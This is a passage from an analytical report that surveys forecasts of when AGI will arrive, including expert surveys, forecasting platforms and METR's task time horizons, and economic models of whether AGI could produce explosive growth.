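- **Our place in time.** AI research began in 1951. If 2018 was a random moment in its history, there is an even chance that it will reach its goal within another 67 years, by 2085. Turchin then supposes that ten times as many researchers make success ten times as likely each year, which moves the date to 2025.

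The historical models and the argument from our place in time are weak. One historical model first gave 2004, then 2024 after Turchin added newer data. He reports that Andrey Korotayev, who reviewed such models, thinks they indicate the end of the old acceleration and the start of a global slowdown. The argument from our place in time gives 2085 or 2025 depending on one assumption about researchers, and Turchin calls it speculation. The parameter trend was a better guess in 2021, but Hoffmann's scaling results soon gave developers a reason to add data instead of more parameters.

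The survey evidence is better, though Turchin describes it differently in two papers. The earlier one says that around 10% of researchers expect human-level AI by 2023, while the later one refers to the probability that researchers assign to it. These are different claims, because if every researcher gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by some date, none of them would expect it by then.

Only part of this case depends on scaling. Turchin cites Branwen's calculation that a human-level language model would need about two million times GPT-3's compute, a level the trend at the time would have reached by 2027. Turchin objects that this much compute would cost over a trillion dollars at current prices, and he expects it to become affordable only in the 2030s. He also admits that some of the earliest predictions, for 2021 and 2022, had already failed. His own forecast of a 10% chance by 2030 is harder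 to test, because it would still be consistent with the evidence if nothing happened by then.

### Current surveys and panels

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The definition is stricter than this report's definition of AGI because it includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than human workers.

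The newest round of the AI Impacts survey came out in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024, before the reasoning models and agents of the last two years. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, says that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts kept 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

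For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. The forecasting website Metaculus combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews.

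| Forecast | Who answered, and when | What has to exist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts | Same survey | Machines able to do every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, April–May 2026 | AI better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical jobs | Median 2050, if AGI comes before 2100 |
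| Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters, same panel | Same | Median 2047, same condition |
| Metaculus | About 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Cybernews | 103 researchers, October 2026 | AI that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 66% say it exists or will within five years |

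The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 assumes that most of its expert panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100. The median expert gives that condition an 80% chance of being met. Someone who holds both views should give AGI by 2050 a probability of about 40% (half of 80%), so their median date without the condition is later than 2050. Quoting 2050 without the condition overstates the panel's confidence.

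Other forecasts give probabilities for a fixed year. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports on a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. On average, the study's 69 economists gave a 14% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, meaning AI that does years of research in days and acts as independently as a chief executive. They gave 47% to a "moderate" scenario in which AI runs partly autonomous laboratories and completes complex projects under supervision. The rapid scenario goes beyond AGI, so 14% by 2030 is a high estimate from economists, who have a reputation for doubt.

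The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. A scenario describes one path in detail, so its year should not be quoted as a median forecast. According to Sarma and colleagues, the group defines AGI as AI that matches the best human professionals and can learn new skills.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons underlie many of the earliest forecast dates. To measure a time horizon, METR's researchers fit a curve that shows how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

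If the horizon is now *H* and doubles every *d* months, then:

months until a horizon of *T* = *d* × log₂(*T* / *H*)

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI models can complete half the time. This time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. It doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected the model it uses to estimate horizons, which lowered the recent estimates by up to 20%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* settled on a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

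Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The table projects that figure forward at three growth rates, counting a working week as 40 hours, a month as 167 hours and a year as 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Week-long tasks | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | July 2026 | January 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 4 months | September 2026 | May 2027 | August 2028 |
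| 7 months | February 2027 | May 2028 | June 2030 |

At either of the two faster rates, the best models should already succeed at week-long tasks half the time. METR can't currently tell whether they do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with METR's current tasks.

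To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need tasks that it usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, there are so few failures that one or two different results could move the estimate by many hours. METR could add longer tasks, but timing a skilled person on a month-long task takes a month of that person's work. So the measure stopped working just when it might have shown whether progress was still speeding up.

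Even a clear measurement of the time horizon would not be a measure of AGI, partly because the tasks are mostly in software. A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs, so an employer would care more about the 80% horizon, which is shorter.

### Which forecasts depend on scaling

Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into three groups. One group, the scaling maximalists, expects larger versions of current systems to reach AGI as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s, with AI helping to do the research. They think better algorithms will help, but much less than more compute. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a leading example, predicted in January 2026 that models would reach the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years.

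Paradigm shift advocates also expect AGI to develop from deep learning, but think it needs new ideas. Some have in mind specific improvements, such as better network designs or a combination with symbolic reasoning, and expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s. Others think current systems lack something more basic, such as an understanding of cause and effect, and expect AGI in the 2050s or later.

The remaining group, the economic skeptics, doubt that the economy would respond quickly to AGI. They may accept any date for its arrival, so a person can belong to this group and one of the other two. For example, someone who thinks scaling will produce AGI in 2029 but barely affect output before 2045 is both a scaling maximalist and an economic skeptic.

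An early forecast is poor evidence that the forecaster believes in scaling. Yann LeCun rejects scaling as the route to human-level AI, yet in 2024 he said it would take "several years if not a decade", while allowing that it could take much longer. His central guess is earlier than the median in AI Impacts' survey.

In the Cybernews poll, about 66% of respondents said that AGI already exists or will within five years. On a separate question about method, 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26% said that current methods might be enough, and 19% said that they are enough. Since 66% and 52% add up to 118%, at least 18% of respondents must hold both views and expect the breakthrough soon. The poll is small, and Playtech says little about how Cybernews chose its respondents, so the exact shares deserve little weight, but it is clearly possible to hold both views.

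AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus all ask when AGI will arrive by any route, without asking respondents to assume the Scaling Up Hypothesis. Their dates therefore aren't estimates of when AGI would arrive if the hypothesis were true, and an early median date doesn't confirm the hypothesis.

A researcher could give the hypothesis a 20% chance and still give AGI a 50% chance by 2042. Scaling could then account for at most 20 of those 50 percentage points, so at least 30 would have to come from the chance that someone finds a new method. The AAAI survey suggests that many academic researchers think this way, since most of its respondents doubted that scaling current approaches would work.

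METR's extrapolation comes closer to depending on scaling, because it assumes that current progress continues. But its trend includes the arrival of reasoning models and better software around the model, so it supports only the loose reading of the scaling hypothesis. Only the forecasts of the scaling maximalists and the compute-based models really depend on the hypothesis, and they also need estimates of how much compute AGI requires and how fast compute will grow.

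### How much to trust the dates

The largest known problem with these survey forecasts is that respondents give different answers to questions that should have nearly the same answer. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. Yet in the latest AI Impacts survey, the date for occupations is 56 years later than the date for tasks. AI Impacts found the same kind of gap in earlier rounds, along with wide disagreement between individuals.

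Sarma and colleagues explain the later date partly by saying that automating all labour requires deployment as well as capability. This can't be the whole answer, because the survey question is about when occupations could be automated, whether or not anyone automates them. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large. One plausible reason is that "occupation" makes people picture surgeons and plumbers, while "task" makes them picture something a computer might do. The same survey can be quoted for 2042 or for 2098, so a writer who gives only one date determines which conclusion readers will draw.

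Definitions also complicate other forecasts. Metaculus needs criteria that someone can check, and these are usually easier to meet than a broad idea of AGI, which is probably one reason its dates are so early. In the Cybernews poll, 22% of the researchers say that AGI already exists. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has hinted that GPT-6 Astra may begin the era of AGI, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. A few months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected a stricter target to be 24 years away.

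Critics of AI forecasting have long complained that AGI is always about 20 years away. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of past predictions, based on limited data, which found that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they are asked. The AI Impacts surveys fit this pattern only partly. The median wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024, much faster than it would have if the predicted date had stayed fixed. However, the last two figures fall within the 15-to-25-year range, and another survey would help show whether the forecasts stay there.

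Past forecasts have erred in both directions. Turchin's paper describes a 2016 extrapolation that put AGI between 2021 and 2026, a window that is about to close without agreement that AGI has arrived. Metaculus forecasters put AGI too late, at least by their own later judgement. Their median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 by early 2026. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

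The track record so far makes forecasts of early AGI look worse than forecasts of late AGI, because a prediction of AGI by 2025 can fail in 2025, while a prediction of 2070 can be proven wrong before then only if AGI arrives sooner. Scoring forecasts on shorter-term questions partly corrects for this, and both Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute do so. But skill at short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. In a tournament that Sarma and colleagues cite, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion.

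Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the dispute is much more about the history of technology than about AI itself. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, with skeptics, who doubt that AI can or will do so. They trace the division to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and how technology develops over the long run.

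In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to a general law of acceleration, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Ray Kurzweil accepts that each individual technology eventually levels off, but he thinks a new one always takes over and keeps overall progress exponential. On that basis, he predicts that human and artificial intelligence will merge in the mid-2040s. If scaling stopped working, he could keep the same date and expect another technology to take its place.

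Fisher and Severini are persuasive about forecasts of this kind. Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training, at the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, which suggests that something other than technical knowledge divides them. But evidence about AI clearly does change the forecasts. The median date in the AI Impacts survey moved 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, and thousands of researchers are unlikely to have changed their view of history in that time.

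Fisher and Severini also point out that believing in imminent AGI makes people race to build it first. A widely believed forecast could therefore make AGI arrive sooner by drawing in investors and governments that would otherwise have stayed out. The reviewers who had Turchin remove his dates in 2019 were worried about this.

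## How AGI could speed up economic growth

Economists usually explain output by capital, labour and technology. Capital is the machines, buildings, computers and other goods made to produce other things. Technology is knowledge of how to get more out of capital and labour. People can build more capital and discover more technology, but they cannot manufacture workers. AGI could change growth mainly by removing that limit.

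### Growth when only people can do the work

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory that they revised in September 2025, start from a standard production function, which is a formula for how inputs combine:

*Y* = *F*(*AK*, *BL*)

*Y* is yearly output, *K* is capital and *L* is labour. *A* and *B* measure how productive technology has made capital and labour, respectively. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises output by less, because each addition of capital adds less when labour stays the same. For example, a baker gains a lot from a second oven and almost nothing from a tenth.

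An economy can grow for a while by saving more and building more capital, but each new machine adds less output than the last. Eventually, all the saving is spent replacing machines that wear out. In the long run, output per person grows only as fast as technology makes workers more productive. That rate has been about 2% a year in the richest countries.

Technology comes from research, and the usual formula for it is:

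growth rate of technology = *c* × *R*^λ / *T*^β

Here *R* is research effort, *T* is the current level of technology and *c* is a constant. As before, λ is the return to extra researchers and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. With constant research effort, growth would slow as *T* rose. For technology to grow steadily, research effort must keep rising, and technology then grows λ/β times as fast as effort. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that λ/β is about one third. At that value, research effort has to grow 6% a year for technology to grow 2% a year.

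The number of researchers ultimately depends on the number of people. The United Nations expects population growth to slow considerably this century, so on this theory economic growth should slow too, unless something other than people can do the research.

### Workers that companies can build

If machines can do everything that workers do, the production function becomes a sum:

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

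*K* now includes AI systems and robots. A new machine no longer needs a person to run it, so the tenth oven adds as much output as the second. Trammell and Korinek interpret *A* as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The economy invests part of its output in more machines, which produce more output, and in this formula the return on that investment doesn't fall as machines accumulate.

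The sum describes perfect substitution, which is an extreme case. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output however much there is of the other, while above 1, output can keep rising even if only one input grows. Trammell and Korinek put the present elasticity between capital and labour at 1 or less.

How much additional capital raises output depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers. In an economy where capital initially earns a third of all income, increasing capital 100-fold with the same number of workers raises output 1.5-fold if the elasticity is 0.5, 4.6-fold if it is 1, 16-fold if it is 2, and 34-fold if machines and workers are perfect substitutes.

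Even an elasticity of 2 might not sustain growth. In this example, output per unit of capital would fall towards a ninth of its starting level as capital accumulated. At ordinary rates of saving, that would be too little to replace worn-out machines. Growiec and Prettner (2026) note more generally in *The Economics of p(doom)* that the elasticity needed can be anywhere above 1, depending on the rest of the economy. AGI would have to be a very good substitute for people, though not necessarily a perfect one.

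### How much the machines have to produce

Once machines have replaced labour, a simple formula gives the growth rate:

growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose people save 25% of output, depreciation (the share of capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year) is 5%, and a year's output is worth one third of the capital stock, roughly the ratio in rich countries now. Growth is then 25% × 1/3 − 5%, or about 3%, which is close to the world economy's current growth rate.

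To grow 30% a year at the same saving rate, an economy would need annual output of 1.4 times its capital stock, about four times the present ratio. If a quarter of the capital depreciates each year, as may be true of AI chips, it would need output of 2.2 times its capital stock. So an economy could replace every worker with a machine and still grow at an ordinary rate. Growth becomes explosive only if the machines are cheap compared with what they produce, or if people save much more.

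Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate how cheap they would have to be. The paper gives three possible drivers of explosive growth, and one of them is that the stock of AI workers could expand very quickly. They leave out all technological progress and assume that investment goes partly to ordinary capital and partly to AI workers. Using figures for the US economy, they find that growth exceeds 30% a year if:

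cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

Erdil and Besiroglu assume a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Hardware with that much computing power cost about $15,000 in 2023. The condition then holds if people save at least 20% of output, which is a normal rate. They also find that delays of a few years between investment and new AI workers reduce growth only slightly.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's speed. If replacing a worker takes 10¹⁶ operations a second, as in the networks Cotra imagined, it costs $150,000 and people would have to save all their output. Cheaper hardware could offset this higher cost. If computation becomes 1.5 times cheaper each year, its cost falls tenfold in a little under six years. But if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right that a brain performs 10²⁰ operations a second or more, an AI worker would have cost over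 a billion dollars in 2023.

Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that depreciation is far below 30%. Without depreciation, an economy that saves 20% of its output, and whose annual output is 1.5 times its capital, would grow by 30% a year. If all its capital depreciated at 25% a year, it would grow by only 5%.

Saving is the other way to get faster growth. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which AI eventually does every task people can do, including physical ones. This AGI is more capable than one that only does cognitive work. After full automation, annual output is half the capital stock, and 10% of capital depreciates each year. Growth settles at 18% a year, ten times the rate in the paper's scenario without AGI but well short of explosive.

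Most of that growth comes from saving. In the model, capital returns 40% a year after depreciation, so households save 56% of output. If they saved 25%, the same fully automated economy would grow by 2.5%.

| Case | Saving rate | Depreciation | Output per unit of capital | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital as productive as now | 25% | 5% | 0.33 | 3% |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | 56% | 10% | 0.5 | 18% |
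| The same with less saving | 25% | 10% | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold | 20% | Ignored | 1.5 | 30% |
| Explosive growth, durable machines | 25% | 5% | 1.4 | 30% |
| Explosive growth, short-lived chips | 25% | 25% | 2.2 | 30% |

Saving might well rise. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live on income from capital currently save more than people who live on wages, and automation would shift income from wages to capital. But retired people own a lot of capital and tend to spend it, which lowers saving. A worldwide saving rate of 56% would be far above normal, so it is safer to ask what could raise output per unit of capital.

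Better technology could raise output per unit of capital from a third to 1.4. This would take 72 years if technology raised it by 2% a year, but 15 years at 10% a year. The speed of research after AGI therefore matters a great deal, even in an economy where machines already do all the work.

### Machines that do research

AGI could directly increase the amount of research being done. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain and the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is about as many researchers as the world has now. The capacity of these chips has doubled about every ten months, and at that pace the number of virtual researchers they could run would rise tenfold in under three years.

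A burst of research this large could raise growth for some time, but diminishing returns might then bring it back down. If AI does all research but production still depends on human labour, research effort rises with the capital stock, which rises with output, which rises with technology. Trammell and Korinek show that this loop accelerates without limit only if λ is greater than β. Bloom estimates λ/β at one third, which is too low for that to happen. Automated research would still raise long-run growth modestly. With population growing 1% a year, technology would grow 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%.

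The estimate of one third comes from human research across the whole economy, and there are reasons to think AI research would have better returns. A developer can run a million copies of its best researcher, while a country that expands its research workforce has to hire less able people. After correcting for this decline in ability, one study that Trammell and Korinek cite puts λ/β at about three fifths. Returns also vary by field. Semiconductor efficiency has grown five times as fast as the workforce improving it, which suggests a ratio of about 5. For AI software, the ratio is probably above 1. If chips or software improved only through research in their own field, automating that research would be enough for explosive progress there.

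Other theories of innovation are less favourable. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so research may have a maximum speed, however many researchers there are. The need for profit could also limit research. An inventor earns money from a new process only until somebody improves on it, so if improvements arrive too quickly, nobody recovers the cost of making one. Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which automating part of research reduces growth for this reason. They also suggest that researchers may need information that only real economic activity generates, such as how a product fails in use.

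Explosive growth is more likely if AI automates production as well, which is the first of Erdil and Besiroglu's drivers. More output pays for more machines and more research, and better technology makes all the machines more productive because any number of factories can use the same idea. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, since doubling both the machines and the ideas more than doubles output.

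In the simplest version, growth accelerates if:

λ/β + α > 1

Here α is the share of production that depends on inputs the economy can build, and research depends entirely on such inputs. Today α is about a third, because labour accounts for most of the rest. With λ/β at 0.32, Bloom's pessimistic estimate of the returns to research, α has to rise above 0.68 for growth to accelerate. That would happen if AI did all research and about two thirds of production. If AI did all research and all production, growth would accelerate whatever the returns to research, at least until something nobody can build, such as land or energy sources, became scarce.

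Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They report that Davidson put the chance at 30% in 2021, assuming that sufficiently advanced AI exists. These estimates are judgements by people who largely accept the same models, so the gap between them gives some idea of how much uncertainty the models leave.

### Feedback between industries

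Research in one industry also helps research in others. Better chips let developers run more AI researchers, who can improve both software and chips, and higher output helps fund this work. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model this as a network of research sectors. Growth becomes explosive if the technological feedback between sectors and the economic feedback from higher output together outweigh diminishing returns. In their simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, output reaches a singularity within six years when AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

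This result is surprising because the 5% figure suggests that explosive growth might not require AI to replace most workers first. But the simulation makes a strong assumption, that software research is fully automated from the start. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress that the word "automation" can obscure. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. Raising efficiency is like adding more automated researchers. It would not let them do tasks that only people can do, and if such tasks remain, the automated researchers may spend much of their time waiting for people.

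Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating AI progress, assuming that AI already does the research. The estimates are about 50% for better software alone, 65% for better chip technology alone, and 80% for building more chips. Building more chips is the most likely to work but also the slowest, because it requires new chip factories.

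### Ten thousand years of acceleration, 150 years of steady growth

Growth of 30% a year has never happened, but world growth has accelerated before. According to Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, world output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3% around 1400, and faster than 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. If this pattern simply continued, we would expect the next one, from 3% to 30%, within decades.

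Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a power law to estimates of gross world product going back to 10,000 BCE. On this curve, the growth rate doubles each time the number of years left before a final date halves, and output becomes infinite on that date, which is 2047 in Roodman's fit. He also built a model that allows for random events. Its median estimate for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

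The obvious objection is that growth stopped accelerating long ago. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Roodman's curve fits this period badly. Its final date, 2047, was 100 years away in 1947 and 25 years away in 2022, so the growth rate should have quadrupled between those years. Instead it stayed roughly constant.

Davidson argues that the mechanism behind the acceleration broke down around 1880. For most of history, more output meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. Then families in rich countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. More output still led to more capital, but no longer to more people. The models that explain the earlier acceleration would predict that growth would then stop speeding up, which is roughly what happened.

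AI that substitutes well for people would again let economies turn output into workers. More output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. If the theory is right, growth should then accelerate, and it has been steady for the past 150 years because nobody could turn output into workers.

Some historical evidence supports the theory. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had little or no contact with each other for thousands of years. The more people a region had in 10,000 BCE, the more advanced its technology was in 1500. This is what we would expect if more people have more ideas. But five regions is a very small sample, and Eurasia may have led because it started with better plants and animals to farm.

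Other evidence counts against the view that growth has accelerated smoothly through history. Growth rose faster around the Industrial Revolution than Roodman's own model predicted. Most economic historians explain that period by a change in the structure of the economy, after which growth was permanently higher. If they are right, growth jumped once and there is no smooth acceleration to resume, although another jump is still possible. Estimates of ancient output are too uncertain to decide between the two views.

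Steady growth is also hard to explain, because in most growth models output per person grows at a constant rate only if some parameter has exactly the right value. If the value is slightly different, growth either accelerates without limit or slows toward zero. Davidson puts about 75% probability on the theory that recent steady growth depended on a steadily growing population, in which case steady growth will not last. He therefore considers both explosive growth and stagnation plausible by 2100.

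Most economists seem to doubt the fast case. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert gave at least a 90% chance that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100, and the mean estimate was 2.1%. But the survey did not mention AI and showed them growth rates only since 1900, so it is better evidence of what economists expect without AGI than with it.

The long-run data support the idea that growth accelerates when output can produce more workers, but they don't support any particular date for AI to speed up growth. Roodman's curve contains no information about AI, so 2043 is only the year in which growth would have reached 30% a year if a trend that ended in the nineteenth century had continued.

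### The passage from partial to full automation

The formulas so far compare an economy without AI labour to one in which AI has fully replaced human workers. Growth could be faster during the transition than after it. Erdil and Besiroglu's remaining driver is that automating a great deal of work in a short time raises the level of output, and the growth rate is high while output rises to its new level.

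The effect of full automation on output depends on how much capital is available. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, the economy starts with equal amounts of capital and labour, and full automation doubles output. In another, it starts with ten times as much capital as labour, and output rises eleven-fold. Annual growth would reach 30% only if the doubling happened within 2.6 years, or the eleven-fold increase within nine.

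*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. In the model, effective compute determines which tasks AI can do. As AI does more tasks, it speeds up its own development by raising the profits from AI, which brings in more investment, and by helping to design better chips and algorithms.

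*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years for the change and a median AGI date of 2045, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Newer figures for algorithmic progress have since moved the date to 2030, but the earlier date doesn't show whether the change itself would be faster or slower. Output would have to rise 2.6-fold for growth to average 30% a year over those 3.6 years. That seems difficult from cognitive work alone, because factories, hospitals and building sites would still need people for physical work. Davidson's 3.6 years also measure what AI could do, and companies may take much longer to use it.

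Korinek and Suh simulate how the economy changes as AI automates more tasks. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do more complex tasks each year. If some tasks are always too complex for machines, AI takes over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and output grows about 2% a year, much as it does now. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it and can do every task. Korinek and Suh simulate this case with full automation after 20 years and after 5 years, the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. In the five-year version, growth speeds up sooner and wages collapse after about three years.

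In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large fraction of tasks but leaves a long tail that machines can't do. Wages collapse at first because there are too many workers for the remaining tasks. Around the ninth year, the economy has built enough capital for labour to become scarce again, and wages rise with output. The early years of this scenario look much like those of the aggressive AGI scenario, so a sudden fall in wages would not by itself show that full automation was coming.

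Korinek and Suh assume that automation proceeds at a fixed pace whatever happens to the economy. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead links three models in a loop. Investment in chips and research raises effective compute, effective compute determines how much work AI can do, and AI's work raises output, part of which is reinvested. The model also includes adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand chip production or other capital very quickly.

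This is more realistic, because the date of AGI and the rate of growth depend on each other. But in the basic version of *GATE*, a benevolent planner with perfect foresight makes all the investment decisions. If the planner knows that AI will eventually do all work, building data centres years in advance is worthwhile. Real investors don't know this, and they also can't collect all the benefits of research that others will copy. Users of *GATE* can switch on uncertainty and underinvestment to allow for both, and its developers expect uncertainty to make investment and automation more gradual. The basic version is therefore more useful for estimating how fast growth could be than for predicting how fast it will be.

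*GATE* also leaves out data shortages, the creation of new kinds of work, and all technological progress unrelated to AI. Omitting data shortages probably makes growth in the model too fast, while omitting non-AI progress probably makes it too slow.

### Growth at the pace of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AGI can do all valuable work if it has enough compute, including physical work through machines that it controls. He distinguishes work that growth depends on, such as producing food and energy, from work that people value but that the economy could keep growing without, such as crafts and perhaps academic economics. He concludes that in the long run, as compute becomes abundant, AI takes over at least part of every kind of work that growth depends on, while some of the other work may stay with people.

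Leaving that other work aside, long-run output is:

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

*Q* is the economy's total compute, *H* is the compute needed to replicate everything people do, and *A* is the output per unit of compute. *H* stays roughly constant while *Q* keeps growing, so in the long run output grows at the same rate as compute. People still earn wages, though no more than the cost of the compute that could replace them, and their share of total income shrinks towards zero.

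Three estimates based on the past growth of computing put long-run economic growth at around ten times its present rate. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or 29% a year. Growiec and Prettner expect growth after full automation to rise towards 20% to 30% a year, the historical pace of Moore's Law. In Robin Hanson's 2001 model, as described by Erdil and Besiroglu, growth rises from 4.3% a year to around 40%, again because computing capacity improved at about that rate. The first two estimates are close to the threshold for explosive growth, and Hanson's is above it.

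Restrepo finds no singularity, even when AGI also does scientific research, partly because he takes the growth of compute as given. In *GATE*, by contrast, the economy buys compute with its output. If output grew 30% a year, a fixed share of it went to compute, and chips kept getting cheaper at the recent rate, compute would nearly double each year. By Restrepo's formula, output would eventually nearly double each year too, which would pay for even faster growth in compute. Growth would keep accelerating until chips stopped getting cheaper or factories could not expand any faster.

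His formula also shows why growth might not rise much when AGI first arrives. Compute contributes to growth in proportion to its share of output, and at first that share could be tiny. Trammell and Korinek's 10 million virtual workers would be about 0.3% of a world workforce of 3.5 billion. Even if their number doubled every ten months (about 130% growth a year), they would add only 0.4 percentage points to growth in the first year. At that pace they would match the human workforce after about seven years, or after 23 years if compute grew 29% a year.

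## Why growth might stay moderate or arrive late

The models that predict explosive growth assume that machines can replace people in almost all work. If part of the work still needs people, that part can hold back everything else.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones base this argument on an observation the economist William Baumol made in 1967. When productivity rises quickly in an industry such as farming, its products become cheap and it shrinks as a share of the economy. Industries that improve slowly, including many services, take up a growing share of spending. This pattern, known as Baumol's cost disease, means growth depends more and more on work that is essential and hard to improve.

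In one model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so tasks complement one another. For example, a restaurant with unlimited food can still serve only as many guests as its waiters can handle.

### An example with two groups of tasks

Suppose the economy consists of two equally important groups of tasks with an elasticity of 0.5 between them. Output is then:

*Y* = 1 / (½ / *X*₁ + ½ / *X*₂)

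*X*₁ and *X*₂ are the amounts of work done in each group. If both start at 1, output is 1. If AI raises *X*₁ tenfold, output rises to 1.8. If AI makes *X*₁ unlimited, the first term disappears and output reaches 2, so unlimited productivity at half of all tasks only doubles output.

A doubling of output adds about 7 percentage points to annual growth if it is spread over ten years, or about 2.3 if it is spread over thirty. Once the doubling is complete, output grows only as fast as the remaining work improves.

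In this calculation, the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the other group, *X*₂ would double and output would reach 4, which adds 15% a year over ten years or 4.7% over thirty. Erdil and Besiroglu include this effect, which matters a great deal when AI can do most of the work. The table shows how many times larger output becomes if AI does its share of the tasks without limit.

| Share of tasks left to people | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay | Elasticity 0.3, workers move | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay | Elasticity 0.5, workers move |
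|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 7.2 | 4 | 16 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |

Ten years of 30% growth multiply output almost fourteenfold. In this table, output never grows that much if AI leaves half the tasks to people, but it easily does if AI leaves 10% and workers can move to those tasks.

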